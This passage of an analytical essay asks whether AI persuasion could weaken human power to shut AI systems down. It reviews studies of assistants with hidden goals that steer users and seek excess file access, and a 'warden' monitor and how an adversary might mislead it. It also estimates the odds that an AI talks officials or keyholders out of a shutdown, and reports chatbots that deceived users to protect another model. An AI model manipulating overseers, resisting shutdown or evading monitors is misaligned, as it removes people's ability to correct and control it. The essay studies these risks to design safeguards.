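| Investment | Sell a fund with a high fee and a worse expected return | 45 points |
| Board pitch | Win support for a risky plan | 38 points |
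| Hiring | Get the weaker candidate hired | 19 points, which could be chance |

In the file-access task, the participant was setting up a simple website with a coding agent that needed access only to the project folder. The adversarial agent tried to get permission to read and change everything in the home folder, where people usually keep their personal files. An agent with that permission might find passwords or keys to other systems.

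The investment task best supports the claim that AI can persuade people against their own interests, because participants were trying to maximise their returns. But the 65.4% is the share of decisions that matched the hidden goal, and some participants might have made the same decisions without AI. Every participant had an AI assistant, so we can't tell how many. With two job candidates, for example, a coin toss would match the hidden goal half the time. The evidence for the warden's effect is firmer because it comes from comparing two groups, though each group had only about 30 adversarial conversations per task.

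The warden also led participants to make the right decision 8.6 points less often when the assistant had no hidden goal. In the hiring task, it tended to flag ordinary discussion of the candidates as an attempt to steer the user. False warnings about file access did less harm, because users typically offered a few specific files instead of a folder.

Whether the warden is worth using depends on how often assistants have hidden goals. It prevents 35 bad decisions in every 100 adversarial conversations and causes about 9 in every 100 honest ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, it does more good than harm only when at least one conversation in five is adversarial. If only one in 100 is adversarial, the warden is worth using only if a bad decision caused by manipulation is at least about 24 times as harmful as one caused by the warden. That would rule out a warden for most everyday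 uses of AI, but wrongly abandoning a shutdown could easily be that much more harmful.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations, with AI models in place of human users. The adversary succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one, and 10.8% when the warden was the same model as the adversary. Encouragingly, this suggests that a warden doesn't need to be as capable as the AI it watches. But the adversaries were following instructions. If a model developed a goal of its own, a copy acting as its warden might have the same goal and stay silent. The instructions also didn't mention a warden, and an adversary that knew about one could try to mislead it as well as the user.

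Warning people beforehand takes less effort. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* used a general text explaining that someone can instruct a model to persuade or manipulate, and a more specific one that also named the side the AI was arguing for. An official hardly needs the specific warning when an AI argues against its own shutdown, but it would be more useful when the AI's interest is less obvious, such as when it recommends another week of tests.

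I know of no experiment on whether an AI can persuade users to keep a copy of it. The campaign to keep GPT-4o available suggests that some users would want to without encouragement. But users of a hosted model don't have its weights, so the AI would have to persuade someone who does.

### Three people and one AI

Suppose three officials share the power to stop an AI, and the AI talks to each of them. Each gives in independently, with the probability Wachowiak and colleagues measured, which was 65.4% without a warden and 30.4% with one. The number of officials the AI has to persuade depends on how many it takes to stop it.

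| Who can stop the system | How many the AI must persuade | Chance that it stays on | Chance with wardens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one official | All three | 0.654³ = 28% | 3% |
| Any two together | Two | 72% | 22% |
| Only all three together | One | 1 − 0.346³ = 96% | 66% |

Letting any one official stop the system therefore protects best against persuasion, though it makes needless shutdowns more likely. Even with wardens, a rule that all three must agree to stop the system fails two times in three.

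Without wardens, one official would give in 65% of the time, and a five-member committee deciding by majority would give in 77% of the time. The committee does worse because each member is more likely than not to give in, so adding members makes it more likely that a majority will. With wardens, the rate falls from 30% for one official to 22% for a committee of three and 17% for a committee of five. Adding members helps only if most of them can resist, so it makes sense to protect each one first.

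These calculations assume that the three officials decide independently, which is unlikely when one AI speaks to all of them. An argument that works on one may work on the others, and the AI can learn from each conversation. An official it has persuaded may also help persuade the rest. If all three always decided alike, the system would stay on 65% of the time under every rule. If they decided alike in half of all cases and independently in the other half, it would stay on 47% of the time when any one official could stop it and 81% of the time when all three had to agree to stop it. Letting any one official stop the system would then give much less protection than the table suggests.

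Contact between the officials can also help. If the AI tells one of them that a shutdown would endanger patients and another that the fault is already fixed, they may notice the inconsistency when they compare what it told them. Yudkowsky proposed a version of his game in which the AI could speak secretly to each member of a committee and the members could report what it had said, but he didn't have time to play it.

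The 65.4% may not apply to trained officials. Wachowiak and colleagues' participants were 30 years old on average, were new to the assistant and were dealing with imaginary companies and funds. Officials would know more and have more at stake, though they might also be used to relying on the system. In one of the simulations, an isolated AI asked its safety operator for unrestricted internet access, but a language model played the operator. The researchers found that any single model was a poor predictor of how people behaved, so this simulation is weak evidence of how human operators would respond.

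### Officials who ask an AI whether to act

An AI can influence a decision about whether to shut down a different AI. For example, an official might ask an ordinary chatbot whether the evidence justifies a shutdown order, and then question the chatbot's answer.

The study behind *GenAI as a Power Persuader* involved 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, according to Stackpole (2026) in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, reports that 72 of them tried to check GPT-4's answers while deciding which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The harder they pushed, the more strongly GPT-4 defended its original recommendation, even when it was wrong. It sometimes apologised but kept the same conclusion.

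Walsh doesn't report how many consultants accepted a wrong recommendation, which is the outcome that matters most for human control. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. If it didn't, defending the first answer may not have been a failure. These are good reasons to test current models before applying the result to them, but the result still suggests that an AI's second answer shouldn't be treated as confirmation of its first. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and having separate AI systems criticise the output, which resembles the use of a warden.

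In a more recent study, *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's own position affects its advice. They gave six models 220 contested questions, including 20 about how far people should trust or rely on AI, and first made each model choose a side. Then, in a new conversation, a simulated user who leaned one way asked for help thinking the question through.

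The models criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when the user leaned against the model's side, and in 16% when the user agreed with it. In 85% of the critical replies, the model didn't disclose that it had a view of its own. All the models could argue convincingly for either side when asked, so the slant in their advice wasn't due to a lack of ability.

The models differed on public policy. GPT-5.6 Terra and two others mostly followed the user's view, Grok 4.6 pushed its own, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer usually gave no verdict. A model that follows the user might therefore give an official who is reluctant to order a shutdown new reasons not to, while a model that doesn't might argue against an official who is ready to order one. Pradhan and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, and they used only one wording for each type of request.

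In the three open-weight models, Pradhan and colleagues could usually tell from the model's internal activity whether it agreed with the user. They argue that developers could train models to disclose this, as a possible remedy. Disclosure wouldn't make the advice neutral, but an official would know to seek a second opinion.

There is also evidence that models favour AI itself. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for recommendations about investments, studies, careers and start-ups. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first. Because AI may really have been a good choice, they also had the models estimate salaries. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the estimate by about 10%, but actual salaries for the AI jobs were only 2.7% higher. If a similar bias affects estimates of what an AI service is worth,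 which nobody has tested, a model could exaggerate what would be lost if the service were shut down.

Models may not be neutral about other models either. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a study in which chatbots defied orders and deceived users who asked them to delete another model. An official who uses one AI to investigate or switch off another therefore needs a way to confirm what the first one did.

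### Voters and lawmakers

If lawmakers never create a power to order a shutdown, nobody has to persuade an official not to use it. AI could influence lawmakers directly, or by changing what voters think and do.

The evidence on voters is mixed. One openly persuasive conversation can change their opinions a good deal, but most of the effect fades, and eight weeks of hidden persuasion hardly changed them. Getting people to sign a petition was easier.

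A petition doesn't need the support of most voters. The campaign to keep GPT-4o collected about 24,000 signatures. In the petition experiments, AI persuasion added 13 to 20 signatures per 100 conversations. At that rate, an AI could add another 24,000 by talking to 120,000 to 190,000 people, a tiny fraction of a leading chatbot's users. The participants were paid to take part, so a real campaign would probably need many more conversations. OpenAI also refused the GPT-4o campaign's demand, so a petition with this many signatures can still fail.

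Burtell and Woodside also warn that people may misjudge how popular an idea is. Someone could use AI to write thousands of messages that appear to come from different members of the public. A lawmaker might then oppose a shutdown bill because voters seem to hate it, even if the messages changed no voter's mind. Lawmakers could guard against this by giving more weight to properly sampled opinion polls than to letters and comments.

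Passing a law usually takes months, which gives opponents time to answer false claims and journalists time to find out who is behind a campaign. Persuasion is therefore probably less dangerous here than in an emergency. The exception is a developer using its own chatbot to campaign against regulation, because the chatbot could reach millions of people in private and outsiders might not see what it told them. Users might still notice the bias, as they did in the hidden-persuasion study.

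### Reasons for doubt

People can refuse to listen. Moody notes in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* that participants in the debating experiments gave the persuader an average of 14 minutes, which may be more sincere attention than most people give to opposing views in daily life. An official could decide beforehand not to discuss a shutdown with the system.

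More capable models are not always much more persuasive. Bocconi University describes a 2025 study in which 24 models of very different sizes wrote messages of about 200 words on US policy. The researchers concluded that making models bigger would not by itself make them much more persuasive. Those models are old now, but later experiments had similar results. Human control therefore doesn't have to weaken as fast as AI improves.

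AI persuasion may also depend more on trust built over time than on a sales pitch. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post, argues that an AI that has given excellent advice for a year has earned its user's trust. Checking everything it says would slow the user down, so the user may not notice the one piece of advice that is wrong. I find this more worrying than the AI-box games because the AI needs no extraordinary argument, and a policy of not discussing shutdown with the system wouldn't help if the official relied on its reports about everything else.

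Rival advisers and physical checks can reduce that reliance. One team, using a different AI, could argue for stopping while another argues against it. Someone could inspect the servers or collect network records that the system can't alter. Officials could also agree in advance that certain findings, such as an agent creating unauthorised accounts, will lead to a pause without further discussion. The AI would then have to argue about whether the event happened, which people can check, instead of whether it matters. Pauses should be short because some would be unnecessary.

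With such measures in place, the fourth step of the argument is too strong. No single safeguard is reliable enough to depend on alone, but the warden more than halved an adversary's success even though it used a weaker model. Greater persuasiveness will weaken human control if safeguards stay as they are, but people can improve them.

### Keyholders and existing copies

Persuasion can't change how a chip checks licences, but the person who holds the signing key can be persuaded to sign a licence by mistake, and the chip will accept it like any other.

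If a licence needs signatures from three of five keyholders, an AI would have to persuade three of them to keep itself running. At the rates in Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment, it would succeed 77% of the time, or 17% with wardens. A keyholder who deals with thousands of routine renewals might also sign one without considering it. As a precaution, keyholders could decide without any contact with the AI, using evidence from people who don't depend on it. The AI could still influence the people who gather the evidence, but this is harder if several groups gather it separately.

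Persuasion makes the least difference when many people already have copies of a model. If each of 1,000 holders has a 1% chance of refusing to stop using it, at least one will almost certainly refuse, so a complete shutdown is already very unlikely. If AI persuasion raises each holder's chance of refusing to 5%, the expected number of refusals rises from 10 to 50, which matters if the harm grows with the number of copies in use.

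If three officials must all agree to stop a hosted model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, a necessary shutdown fails 14% of the time. If persuasion raises each official's chance of refusing to 30.4%, the level with a warden, the shutdown fails 66% of the time. Persuasion can therefore weaken control most over hosted models, which are otherwise the easiest to stop.
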